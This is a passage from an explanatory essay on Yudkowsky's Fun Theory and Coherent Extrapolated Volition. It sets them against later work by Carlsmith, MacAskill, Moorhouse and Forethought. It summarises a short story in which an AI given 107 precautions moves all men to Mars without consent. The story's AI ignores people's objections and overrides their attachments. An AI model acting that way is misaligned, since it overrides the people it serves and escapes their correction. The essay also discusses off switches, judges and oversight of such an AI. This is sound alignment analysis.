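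*Building Weirdtopia*, which followed it, turns the method into an exercise. For each subject, the writer describes a utopia, a dystopia and a "weirdtopia" that fits neither expectation. In the utopia for science, well-educated citizens treat scientists like rock stars, and in the dystopia the government bans stem-cell research. In the weirdtopia, people keep science secret, and someone who knows only the basics has made revolutionary discoveries for himself. Yudkowsky left the economic, sexual, governmental, technological and cognitive weirdtopias for readers to invent. One reader proposed a president who is chosen at random and never told, while officials follow him around and carry out anything he says that sounds like a decree. Yudkowsky wrote that originality was enough for fiction, but that for fun theory the weirdtopia had to be at least arguably better than the utopia.

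Yudkowsky was clear that shocking people doesn't make you right, since most possible changes make things worse. Suppose, for illustration, that one possible future in a hundred is better than the present, that every better future would shock us, and that nine in ten of the others would too. A future that shocks us then has about a 1.1% chance of being better, up from 1% before we knew it was shocking, while a future that doesn't shock us has no chance. So if Yudkowsky is right that better futures would shock us, the method can help an author notice that his world is too comfortable, but it provides little evidence that a shocking world is a better one.

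One reader questioned the Franklin example, suggesting that Franklin might be horrified because some things in our world are horrifying, and that we might have trouble noticing if moral thinking had got worse since his time. Another answered that Franklin would be horrified either by real evils, such as nuclear weapons, or by the end of old taboos, and that lifting such taboos is most of what we mean by moral progress. A reader pointed out in a further reply that the people who held those taboos probably thought them as basic as any other value. Whoever judges which changes were improvements will be influenced by their own values.

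Alicorn thought the method was useful for writing fiction but not for designing a home. She likes comfort, and her house is the right way up and has its plumbing in the bathrooms. Another commenter, taw, remarked that people in printed utopias never watch videos of kittens, though many people on the internet greatly enjoy them. An author who tries to avoid the familiar may leave out ordinary pleasures that almost everybody would want to keep.

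The method also acted on only one person's taste, Yudkowsky's. He added ideas that offended him and came to like some of them, such as getting rid of textbooks. This may have freed him from some assumptions of 2009, but Alicorn, who wants people to tell her things, would find his new preferences just as much a matter of personal taste.

### Minds beyond human scale

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished in 2021 between concrete and sublime utopias. Concrete utopias describe life on a human scale, such as a friend's hope of sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games all day. Carlsmith mainly objects that they are too small. He quotes Bostrom making the same point as Yudkowsky about apes who expect only more bananas from becoming human.

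Sublime utopias emphasise how far a good future would exceed our understanding. This avoids the mistake about bananas but can leave nothing to care about. "Eternal union with God" invites fewer objections than endless hymns, but it is also harder to want. To address this, Carlsmith suggests starting from the best moments people have had and imagining going much further in the same direction. He expects that a real utopia would be very strange, but that we would recognise in it what we valued in those moments.

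The laws about learning and growth similarly begin with something people know, such as the pleasure of solving a first Rubik's Cube, and extend it to minds that nobody can picture. A mind the size of a planet would still find some problems too easy and others too hard. Law 13 applies almost as widely, because a more powerful being can arrange the plans of any being that makes them. But advice about savannas, the sexes and six billion rivals would be of little use to a planet-sized mind, which might not even have a separate life that could improve.

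Shock also does little to help an author imagine much larger minds. Yudkowsky could be offended by a world without textbooks because he understood it, but he would have no idea what was going on in a planet-sized mind's way of life, so it wouldn't offend him. His law 23 warns that large changes to minds go beyond what the person proposing them can imagine.

Carlsmith admits that people might not value anything very different in depth and intensity from what they have now. In that case, the laws with the most human content would be the most useful, because a good future would have to stay on a human scale. He advises against spending much time now on the details of utopia and thinks it is more important to protect the chance that wiser people will one day build it.

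If some laws were reworded to suit any mind and others were offered as opportunities, people could decide where they live, what they learn, how much they make for themselves and whether anyone surprises them. Several moral commitments would remain: that learning and effort are worth having even for someone who could be content without them, that people should go on wanting one another, that no superior being should arrange their lives, however kindly, and that it is sometimes right to put an option out of reach. These commitments are much less restrictive than specifying a walled city with streets of gold, and a violinist and a planet-sized mathematician might both live by them. But Peer would reject the first, and Alicorn has already objected to the last. Both understand what would suit them, so Yudkowsky would have to persuade them that something else is worth wanting.

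## Would a world that obeyed every law be a good one?

Suppose Yudkowsky persuaded everybody to accept all the laws. A world that obeyed them could still be a poor one if the list left out something important. The laws might also conflict, so that no world could obey them all. Yudkowsky allowed for both possibilities at the end of *31 Laws of Fun*, where he left the reader to satisfy every law at once and admitted that the list was incomplete. Three days later he published an argument that makes an incomplete list look dangerous.

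### What a single omission can cost

In *Value is Fragile* (29 January 2009), Yudkowsky claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals and metamorals reliably and in detail. Metamorals are presumably the standards people use to revise their morals. He thought a full defence would include three quarters of what he had written on Overcoming Bias, so he mostly gave examples.

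A powerful mind could have almost every human value except the dislike of repetition. It would explore only as much as was worthwhile, as an efficient gambler almost stops trying the worse slot machine. Then it would replay the best experience it had found everywhere it could reach, until the end of time. Each replay might be wonderful, but Yudkowsky thought such a future would be dull and pointless. Another mind might know which feelings people enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something. It would feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery without having done either. A mind without consciousness might make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure this is possible.

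He didn't think every omission would be fatal. In *In Praise of Boredom* he called listing the most important human qualities a fool's errand, but named sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He thought losing any one would eliminate most of the future's expected value, though people might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only those three. Law 4 covers boredom and law 21 covers sympathy. No law explicitly requires the inhabitants to be conscious, but a world with more joy than sorrow presumably has to contain conscious beings.

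Yudkowsky expected some readers to say they would happily leave the galaxy to beings with quite different aims. He replied that he would too, and that a galaxy of strange people pursuing incomprehensible goals is what the future looks like if things go right. But wanting such variety is a human value, and a mind that lacks it, such as an AI that wants only paperclips, has no reason to produce any.

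This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that interesting futures will arise by themselves. It doesn't establish how much of human morality a future has to inherit, which could be three qualities or several hundred. The examples also assume that one mind with incomplete goals controls everything. If many parties shared the future, someone who didn't mind repetition would waste only their own share. The argument is therefore strongest in the case Yudkowsky expected, where a single AI soon overtakes everyone else.

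### One hundred and seven precautions

Yudkowsky had already written a short story about a failed utopia whose designer had been very careful. He published it on 21 January 2009, the day after his essay against artificial lovers. Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell, younger than he was, with a fingertip he lost years ago restored and his wedding ring gone. Beside him is the most beautiful woman he has ever met, who says she was born five minutes ago. A withered figure appears and explains that a "wise fool" once found an infant genie, meaning an AI that could improve itself, and raised it in secret. He wished only for people to be happy, because he thought this wish contained all others. He also gave the genie 107 precautions, and one day it grew up over about three hours.

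The AI had concluded that men and women can make each other only somewhat happy, because neither sex is close enough to what the other wants. So it moved all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere very far away, and created conscious partners designed to suit each sex. The men's partners are called verthandi, after a Norse goddess of fate. Nobody ages, injuries heal, guards in the air prevent killing, and food is easy to gather, but people must rebuild science and technology for themselves. The AI expects people to be considerably happier in about a week. Stephen loves his wife, wants none of this, and asks the AI to die.

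The story mentions only a few of the precautions, and most of them work.

| Precaution | Did it hold? | What happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Never want to lie | Yes. The AI calls itself evil and tells Stephen that his wife will not stay faithful | People heard the truth only after the change |
| Never want to tamper with minds | Yes. It altered only bodies and surroundings | It chose surroundings that would change whom people loved |
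| Never want to arrange people's lives | Perhaps, since it planned nobody's days | It chose everyone's planet and offered everyone a new partner |
| Die once 90% of humanity asks | Yes, while Stephen is still talking to it | Everything it had made stayed in place |

No precaution required the AI to stop when people objected. It could predict every argument Stephen would make and knew how people would have wanted it to behave, but its maker had not programmed it to care, because he knew that people can be mistaken about what will make them happy. Nor had he told it to value existing promises and attachments, except as sources of happiness. The rule that it must die once 90% of people asked for its death couldn't make up for this, because they could ask only after learning what it had done.

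Stephen's new world obeys many of the laws. People live in a flowering landscape (law 6), make things with their own hands (law 10) and suffer no crippling accidents (law 24), and the AI soon leaves them alone (law 14). The world breaks law 21, on perfect partners, and law 13, because a godlike AI decided all at once where everybody would live. The AI changed the environment before minds, in line with law 23, but laws 22 and 23 both leave room for small mental changes. The AI was absolutely banned from changing minds, so it put the sexes on different planets instead.

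Many readers defended this world. Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. But he admitted that he would probably press a button to swap our world for this one, because people are dying now and the survivors would have longer to build a better AI. One reader suggested the word "mehtopia" for a future much better than the present but much worse than it could be. Others answered the defenders by naming the people they would lose, such as fathers, friends and children of the other sex.

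One reader thought the worst part was that by the time the men and women had built spaceships, they would no longer want to reunite. Another argued that the AI had changed people's desires wholesale, and that doing so indirectly made no difference. This seems right, and it means that a ban on tampering with minds offers little protection against something that can choose all of a person's circumstances. Another reader compared commenters who proposed further precautions to sailors who watch an iceberg go through 7,000 hulls and ask for a ship with 7,001.

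### Laws that get in each other's way

Even designers who left nothing out might be unable to satisfy all the laws at once. Under law 18, people shouldn't be surrounded by dangerous temptations, but under law 13 they should be allowed to make their own destinies. Yudkowsky proposed locks on powers such as brain editing to reconcile the two. However, laws 5 and 11 require people to keep getting smarter and stronger. Suppose that opening a lock takes 30 years of study and that people learn 2% faster each year. After a century the same lock would take about four years to open, and after two centuries about seven months, so the temptation would be within easy reach again.

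The designers could make the lock harder every year to keep pace, but then the rules would no longer be stable, and somebody halfway through her studies might have to start again. Yudkowsky answers that anyone who can open a lock will understand the danger. This is plausible for guns, which are no more dangerous when their owners are clever, but less so for brain editing, because a cleverer person can make larger and stranger changes to herself. If the danger grows with ability, designers have to decide how much freedom to give up for safety, and Yudkowsky doesn't say how.

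Law 9, on pleasant surprises, is compatible with the stable and understandable rules that Yudkowsky recommended under law 13, though the two seem to conflict. People can know all the rules of chess without knowing how the next game will go. Similarly, someone who had read all of a eutopia's laws in a month would not know what her neighbours were about to invent, so she could be surprised without anyone keeping secrets from her.

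Making sure that the surprises are pleasant is harder. Stable rules don't protect particular people, and the surprises that come from gravity are mostly falls. Good rules could make pleasant surprises much more common than nasty ones, but law 8 is that "any particular individual's life" should improve, which an average can't guarantee. If only one person in a million had a decade in which life got worse, that would still be 6,000 people out of six billion. An AI could arrange something nice for each of them, but under law 13, good rules should bring this about without anyone steering individual lives. Friends could do it instead, and hardly anyone minds a friend secretly planning a party. But not everyone has friends who would notice their lives getting worse, so the designers would have to weaken either law 8 or law 13.

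Most of the laws are matters of degree, which makes them easier to weaken. For example, Yudkowsky objected to choreographing people's lives only "to the point that" they no longer need to plan them. The laws are probably consistent if read loosely, but then a very protective world and a very free one could both arguably obey them all, even if one was much better.

### A utopia that might fall far short

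This matters less if a future slightly short of the ideal is only slightly less valuable. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think it can be worth almost nothing by comparison. In *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), they give extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach a value of 1, and they value other futures by comparing them with gambles between those two. A future is worth 0.3 if having it for certain is as good as a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least 0.5, and keep the word "eutopia" for those worth at least 0.9, which is stricter than Yudkowsky's usage.

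They argue that serious moral failure has been normal. Since agriculture began, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and often even the victims didn't see that this was wrong. They think the same is true today. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People with other moral views would point to other catastrophes, such as more than 70 million abortions a year, or the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. These people disagree about what has gone wrong, but each thinks it has deprived the world of a large part of its potential value.

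None of the laws mentions animals. Under law 30, Yudkowsky wrote that a good world would run low on victims, but he didn't say who counts as one. A society that didn't count animals could believe it obeyed every law and still keep its factory farms.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a world they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, they bargain instead of fighting, and science advances safely. Nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Such a world could satisfy most of the laws.

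They list many ways such a world might still lose most of its possible value without anyone in it noticing. It might be too small, since a galaxy of flourishing people could be worth billions of times more than a single solar system. People might own conscious digital minds as they now own software, and even if those minds didn't suffer, their lives could be much worse than they need to be. Or people might give digital minds full voting rights, and the faster-growing digital population might soon decide everything, which would be a disaster if human values matter especially.

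One item on the list bears directly on fun theory. If only pleasant experience matters, a world of effort, friendship and discovery wastes resources that could support blissful minds that do nothing. But a world of such minds loses almost everything if effort, friendship and discovery matter in themselves. Yudkowsky took the second view, so if he was wrong, a world that obeyed all his laws might waste its resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which view is correct, but they argue that no choice is safe on every reasonable view.

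### If the parts multiply

They explain that one flaw can do so much damage because the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than the average. A world of happy, free clones would then score badly because it lacks diversity. The table compares the product and the average of ten factors, each scored between 0 and 1.

| Ten factors | Average | Product |
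|---|---|---|
| All at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Nine at 1 and one at 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| All at 0.933 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

If the value of a world is the product of ten factors, a world that scores 80% on each is worth only about a ninth of the best possible one. If each of the 23 laws about the imagined world were a factor, a society would have to score about 97% on every one to reach half the possible value. Multiplication also makes the weakest factor the most valuable to improve. With nine factors at 0.8 and one at 0.1, raising the worst to 0.2 doubles the total, while raising any other factor by the same amount increases it by only an eighth.

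Moorhouse and MacAskill also choose the scores at random. With five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average score is still 0.5, but the average product is about 0.03. Three in four futures are worth less than 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. So almost every future in this model falls far below the best, even though most get a middling score on most things.

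They present this as a toy model, and its results depend heavily on how we choose the factors. If "relationships" scores 0.8 and we split it into "friendship" and "love", each also scoring 0.8, the world's value drops by a fifth, although nothing in the world has changed. The factors are also unlikely to be independent, because a society that thinks carefully about one moral question will probably think carefully about others. In the extreme case where all five always have the same score, the average product rises from 0.03 to 0.17.

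Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that individual lives work similarly, since a life with everything except relief from severe depression may be closer to an ordinary life than to an excellent one. That is plausible for depression, but the accident victims in the lottery study were happier than most people would guess, so a terrible loss in one part of life doesn't always ruin the rest.

A mixed model seems closer to Yudkowsky's view that only some omissions would ruin a future. Sympathy, boredom and consciousness might multiply everything else, while challenge, surprise and flute-making are averaged. A world without consciousness would then be worth nothing, but announcing Alicorn's surprises in advance would reduce a world's value very little.

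### Does a good world have to be close to the best?

One reply is that common-sense utopia is already nearly as good as a world can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such a view easygoing, and call a view fussy if it implies that very few likely futures come close to the best. They admit that fussiness is hard to believe, because it implies that people should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of many futures that would be truly wonderful. Most people would refuse that gamble, and if they are right to, those futures are worth more than half as much as the best one. But people may refuse only because they dislike risk, and a definition based on gambles can't distinguish that from a belief that eutopia isn't much better than the guaranteed futures.

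They argue that easygoing views are difficult to construct. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, filling the whole Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible, since about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. An easygoing view therefore needs a ceiling on value that humanity could get close to. Suppose one happy solar system reaches half of that ceiling, and misery has a floor equally far below zero. If we score happiness and misery separately, one solar system of misery cancels half of the possible value, however many billions of happy ones there are.

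The alternative is to subtract the misery from the happiness first and apply the ceiling to what remains. This does produce an easygoing view, but it oddly implies that a million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery would be no better than extinction, and that adding one happy solar system would make that future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong. Since the fussy views also imply something few people would accept, it seems reasonable to remain unsure.

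Another reply is that a list can help people avoid bad worlds without describing the best one. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to a particular vision now, and prefers to aim for an intermediate state from which people could reach something better. But he also thinks avoiding disaster may be the smaller part of the task. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the futures that follow survival are on average 10% as good as the best, then raising that 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction. The figures are illustrative, and he concedes that improving a future that is already good may be harder.

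The laws are fairly good at catching bad worlds. The Reverend Hawes's golden city fails as soon as somebody imagines an ordinary day there, and Stephen's Mars fails laws 13 and 21. For this purpose, the list can be incomplete and its laws can conflict, because breaking one is only a reason to look more closely. The list's usefulness also depends on who is using it. The AI in the story had only its wish and its precautions to go on, while a human reader of law 23 already knows that avoiding changes to people's minds doesn't justify breaking up their marriages. But human readers have their own blind spots, and an American slaveholder in 1800 could have imagined a eutopia that seemed to him to obey every law and still had slaves in it.

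## Can fixed constraints and extrapolated values work together?

A slaveholder who checked his plans against the laws would still have needed a way to discover what he was wrong about. Yudkowsky's 2004 plan for an AI that follows what people would want if they knew more and thought better was meant to provide this. If the plan worked, it would correct the slaveholder, but it might also correct the laws, in which case it is unclear what use they would be.

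### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, and "extrapolating" for working this out from what Fred is like now.

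A missing fact doesn't always explain why a person's decision differs from their volition. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind might find that he simply hates Steve, that he also believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. He thought people should not second-guess each other's decisions in this way further than the other person would readily accept, because they are bad at it and too fond of interfering.

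The AI would extrapolate everyone alive as if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky included the last condition because people form their views among other people, and he did not want to know what someone would become alone in a padded cell. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a site he helped start, reduces the list to knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and having better self-knowledge and self-control.

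"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted wishes weighed by strength and clarity, not only by number, so a strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Keeping humanity out of a narrow range of futures should take less agreement than steering it into one, and a wish that present people could not understand should count for more as a veto than as an instruction. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now grasp, that might justify stopping anyone from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but not encouraging people to fill their lives with them. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely instead of guessing.

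Two days after writing this, Yudkowsky decided that the rules for weighing wishes were partly guesses too, and that a strong enough agreement should be able to replace them. But a rule that requires compromise is hard to remove if removing it also requires compromise. He left both versions in the paper.

### Why he wrote in no values of his own

Yudkowsky tested his plan by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. Neither side would want the other to write its own creed into the AI. Each could advise the other to distrust its present opinions, extrapolate them, and include the rest of the world. He concluded that he should follow this advice himself.

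He also thought that any short list of principles would leave out most of what people care about. If human psychology had 245 drives and the programmers managed to copy ten of them roughly into an AI, the AI would completely ignore the other 235. It might, for example, keep everyone from harm by taking away their liberty.

Yudkowsky applied the same caution to rules he liked. His 2004 paper describes a "Nice Place to Live" that is recognisably the world of stable rules he recommended in 2009. But he kept it out of the extrapolation procedure because the rules were complicated guesses and mattered only if humanity wanted to live in such a place. A competent procedure could work them out unaided, and rules built in at the start would be hard to remove. He also said they were too much fun to speculate about. On his mailing list, he banned arguments about what the procedure would decide unless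 people first donated to his institute, with ten dollars buying 48 hours of arguing.

One correspondent worried that a selfish 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise everyone else. Yudkowsky admitted this was a real possibility but refused to add a bill of rights. If he wrote down ten rights, he said, "I would get at least three Wrong." He guessed that whatever replaced the first procedure would include a bill of rights, possibly one that nobody could repeal. In that case humanity, not the programmers, would have chosen it.

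### Binding or redundant

Fun theory also appeals to what people would want on reflection, and the guide that PeerInfinity copied rests its arguments on this. LessWrong adds that people have no basis for values except those they already hold, so fun theory should work from these and not invent new ones. A reader who finishes *Complex Novelty* and decides that she wouldn't want to be Peer is reflecting briefly on what she wants. The AI would do this for everyone, in far greater depth.

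Builders of such an AI who believe in the laws could make them binding. If the extrapolation procedure then showed that people would abandon law 9 after thinking about it, the AI would still have to enforce pleasant surprises. Binding laws would be a higher-level blueprint, fixing the form of every life instead of the activities in it. They would also risk lock-in, because nobody could later correct the builders' mistakes.

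Designers could instead let the extrapolation procedure overrule the laws, which would then be predictions of its output. If the procedure works, any law that matches its output is redundant and any law that conflicts with it is wrong. Working out the laws beforehand may still be good practice, but it wouldn't change the result.

The dilemma is a little less stark than this, because every procedure has some fixed content. Somebody has to decide what counts as knowing more, whose wishes to include and how far to extrapolate them. Yudkowsky hoped that the procedure would revise these choices too, but he expected that different starting points might lead to different results, each satisfactory by its own standard. The builders therefore can't avoid binding the future to some extent, though they can choose what to bind it to.

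In 2009 Yudkowsky came closer to letting the procedure overrule the laws. He wrote in *Value is Fragile* that people give up an old rule only because of a higher rule they also hold. On this view people could outgrow law 9, but only by applying other human values. He also warned there against letting go of the steering wheel, which seems to contradict his 2004 paper, where he forbade programmers to use one. The two are compatible if the wheel stands for human values in general in 2009 and for the private preferences of a few programmers in 2004. The Arbital account, to which he added a note in 2023, does not mention fun theory.

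### Would reflective people agree?

The claim that the laws are redundant assumes that the procedure works, and it can work only if reflection leads people to want some of the same things. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives several reasons to doubt that reflection would lead people to want the same kind of future.

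People now agree about goods such as health and wealth largely because these help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both welcome a cure for malaria. With much more powerful technology, their ideals would diverge. The best life for the hedonist might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the other person might see as a change for the worse. People may also agree now because they have reflected so little. Small differences could grow with further reflection, just as two people who set off from the same spot in directions one degree apart are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres but 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

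Even two people who came to agree that only pleasure matters would still have to settle questions such as which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They might also reflect differently, with one trusting her first intuitions and the other preferring simple theories. Forethought argues that if there are no objective moral facts, nothing guarantees that they will answer these questions the same way. If there are such facts, people might find them so alien that they refuse to act on them. Forethought doubts that you would cancel your partner's birthday present because you suspected that years of ethical reflection would lead you to stop giving their interests special weight.

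Yudkowsky's plan does not need complete agreement. He expected hostile wishes to cancel out, because enemies want opposite things, while people who wish everyone well want roughly the same thing. Arbital gives the example of an AI that finds nearly everyone opposed to being turned into paperclips but permanently divided over pizza toppings. The AI should stop people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings alone. A procedure like this would produce something rather like a structural constraint, with a few shared prohibitions that leave plenty of room for choice. Forethought's doubts are more serious for anyone who hopes the procedure will identify the best future.

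The plan also does not need people to follow their reflective selves, because the AI acts for them. But the AI could then override what people actually say in favor of what they would have said, and law 13 warns against being the pawns of such a power. Yudkowsky's answer was to limit the help. He guessed that people's extrapolated wishes would be only for "emergency first aid" and some breathing space in which to grow up, and not for anyone to decide their future for them. If he was right, extrapolated volition would conflict little with law 13.

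### A future of uniform bliss

Suppose somebody builds and runs the procedure, and it returns a single future in which everyone spends all their time in the same intense, unvarying bliss. They are conscious, but nobody learns anything, attempts anything or needs anyone else, and nobody minds. This future breaks at least laws 3, 4 and 8, and it closely resembles the endlessly replayed experience that Yudkowsky gave as an example of a worthless future. Even if people shouldn't tire of what matters most, this future has nothing at the middle level, where Yudkowsky in *In Praise of Boredom* wanted people to seek novelty.

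The builders had expected the laws to hold. If the result breaks one, they could respond in any of four ways, none of which makes the law strictly binding or simply discards it.

| Role of the law | What the builders do about the bliss | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast | Revise their opinion of the law, the procedure or both | The procedure |
| A warning sign | Stop and look for a fault | The builders, but only to refuse |
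| A minimum | Accept bliss only if it is at least as good as a world that meets the law | Whoever makes the comparison |
| A default | Keep the law for now while people go on thinking | People at a later date |

As a forecast, the law can help people decide whether to run the procedure at all. Afterwards, if it was a good forecast, it can help them judge whether the procedure worked. Suppose the builders thought the procedure 90% likely to work, that a working procedure had a 5% chance of returning uniform bliss, and that a faulty one had a 30% chance. Once they see the bliss, the probability of a fault rises from 10% to 40%. If they had instead given a working procedure a 50% chance of returning bliss, the probability of a fault would fall to about 6%. So a forecast can be useful without constraining the procedure, provided that people have good independent reasons to believe it. Alicorn's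 complaints suggest that law 9 would be a poor forecast, while law 4 is probably a better one.

#### Stopping without steering

The forecast can serve as a warning if somebody can act on it. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the extrapolated outcome and answer only yes or no. He wasn't sure the theory would require one. His general rule was "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers could refuse to go on, leaving humanity no worse off than before, but they could not adjust the outcome to suit themselves.

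Any good future will probably horrify the judge, as the present would have horrified Benjamin Franklin. Even some American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build the extrapolation procedure, look at the result and are appalled that nobody dies gloriously in battle. A judge who rejects uniform bliss for lacking effort might be making the same mistake.

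The judge could do better by looking at how the extrapolated people reached their conclusion. In 1800 some people were already arguing that slavery was wrong, from premises that many of their opponents accepted. If the extrapolated people came to prefer bliss through arguments that a thoughtful person could follow today, their conclusion deserves serious consideration. If at some stage they changed what they enjoy and approved of the change afterwards, their approval means as little as Peer's. Arbital warns against simply asking what civilisation will believe in a thousand years, because by then everyone might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while editing their own brains. Laws 3 and 4 would help the judge decide where to look for a fault, even if they could not establish that there was one.

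However, a judge who sees only the outcome can't make this distinction, and a judge who sees everything will be more tempted to interfere. Arbital describes this as a choice between safety and moral hazard. If nobody looks, an error in the procedure could destroy the world, but if the builders look, they may override any result they dislike. One suggestion is to put the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the builders learn only that the answer was no.

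Arbital also describes a check in which no present-day person sees the result. The AI would extrapolate everyone, then separately extrapolate the people who contributed to the project and let them vote on the result. If they said no, it would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had the power to. The contributors would vote on this second result, and another no would end the attempt. The check is meant to catch a selfish majority, but it would be much less likely to catch a mistaken preference for bliss. The AI would extrapolate the contributors by the same method, so if the method caused the mistake, they would probably approve of bliss too. An independent check would need a judge who has not been extrapolated, and that judge would still have all the prejudices of the present.

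If the programmers could refuse repeatedly, they could also use an off switch to steer the outcome. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since choosing one of three possibilities takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 yes-or-no choices. Sixteen attempts would give them four bits. If they kept refusing until they got a future with plenty of novelty, law 4 would constrain the procedure even though nobody had written it in.

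#### Something to beat

Yudkowsky suggested a minimum standard based on one of his proposals, not on the laws as a whole. He wrote in *Free to Optimize* that, unless it had a terrible flaw he had missed, his world of stable rules "sets a lower bound on the goodness of a solution", so any alternative should be at least as good. He did not say how to compare alternatives with his proposal.

Whether the minimum excludes uniform bliss depends on whose values are used to compare it with a world of stable rules. By the values of the extrapolated people who chose it, bliss is better, so the minimum excludes nothing. By Yudkowsky's own values in 2009, bliss is far worse, so the minimum excludes it and becomes a binding law.

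A less partisan version would let each person compare the two worlds and live in the one they preferred, whether that was stable rules or bliss, so the future would no longer be uniform. Some followers of fun theory would object that a permanent offer of bliss is the sort of temptation law 18 warns against. Yudkowsky also objected to starting from individual choices because the arrangement might be impossible to undo. Humanity acting together could decide to give everyone a separate say, but separate individuals could not redesign the system as a whole.

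The hedonists might have to give up little. Forethought imagines people with ordinary values turning the Milky Way into the kind of utopia they like, while people who want the greatest total wellbeing get all the other galaxies within reach. Both sides would get nearly everything they want, as long as they keep the bargain and the hedonists don't think it a tragedy that anyone is left out of the bliss.

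A minimum could also affect the bargaining. The Arbital account borrows Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which different moral views negotiate. In one version, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if there is no deal. In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in this. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without a deal, other people would face a 99% chance of heaven, worth 1, and a 1% chance of hell, worth −100. The expected value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so they would let the 1% take the whole future in return for not being harmed. If failure to agree led instead to a world of stable rules worth, say, 0.5, nobody would have reason to accept less than 0.5. Yudkowsky did not suggest using his rules in this way. Doing so would give them a practical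 role, but it would also let their designers influence the bargain by choosing what happens without one.

#### Waiting

The builders could also wait while people lived under the laws, or something like them, and considered whether uniform bliss was a good idea. The main argument for waiting is that it can be corrected if it turns out to be a mistake. People who are still learning and arguing can choose bliss later, but people who have entered an unchanging bliss will never reconsider. Yudkowsky made the same kind of argument for starting with a collective procedure, and he advised humanity to "Take it sloooow".

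If bliss is the right answer, waiting loses relatively little, since a thousand years is about one millionth of a future that lasts a billion. But people would still live through a thousand years of ordinary disappointments and whatever pain law 24 allows, and they might never reach the bliss.

Default rules also influence what people eventually decide, as rewards for effort did in Georgia Clay's experiments. People who had lived for centuries under law 3 would probably find a future without effort repellent, and they would mistake their upbringing for the result of reflection. Forethought lists early lock-in among the things that could prevent a very good future even if most people wanted one, and a default that nobody ever revisits is one way lock-in could happen. The builders would therefore need to say in advance how the default could end. Yudkowsky's paper suggests a condition, since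 he expected the AI to give way gradually to direct voting as people became wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. If people who had heard the arguments and could still reject them voted for bliss, that would be better evidence of what they want than any extrapolation.

There may be an interval like this anyway. Arbital advises against trying extrapolated volition with the first very capable AI, because it is too hard to get right. It recommends giving that AI a limited task that removes the immediate danger, after which a later AI could attempt the extrapolation. People would need rules to live by in the meantime, and Fun Theory's laws are a reasonable source of ideas for those rules.

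### What reflection itself requires

Some laws suit these roles better than others. If the extrapolated people decided against the savanna in law 6, we would have no reason to distrust them, because people who live in very good houses can reason well. But if an adviser had chosen which arguments each of them heard, and in what order, so as to lead them all to the same conclusion, their agreement would show the adviser's wishes and hardly anything about their own. The ban in law 13 on making people pawns is therefore partly a condition for trusting the answer, whether or not the people who reflect value their independence.

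This gives the builders a reason to apply law 13 to the process of reflection but not to its outcome. If people reflected freely and concluded that they would like a kind superior to run their lives, law 13 would be a mistaken forecast, and the builders would have no procedural reason to refuse. They would have one if a superior had managed the reflection. Yudkowsky similarly wanted to protect people's thinking. He thought the AI should not argue with humanity or even display its reasoning, because "We should invent our own philosophies", and he said he needed to make his own decisions so that he could grow up and vote.

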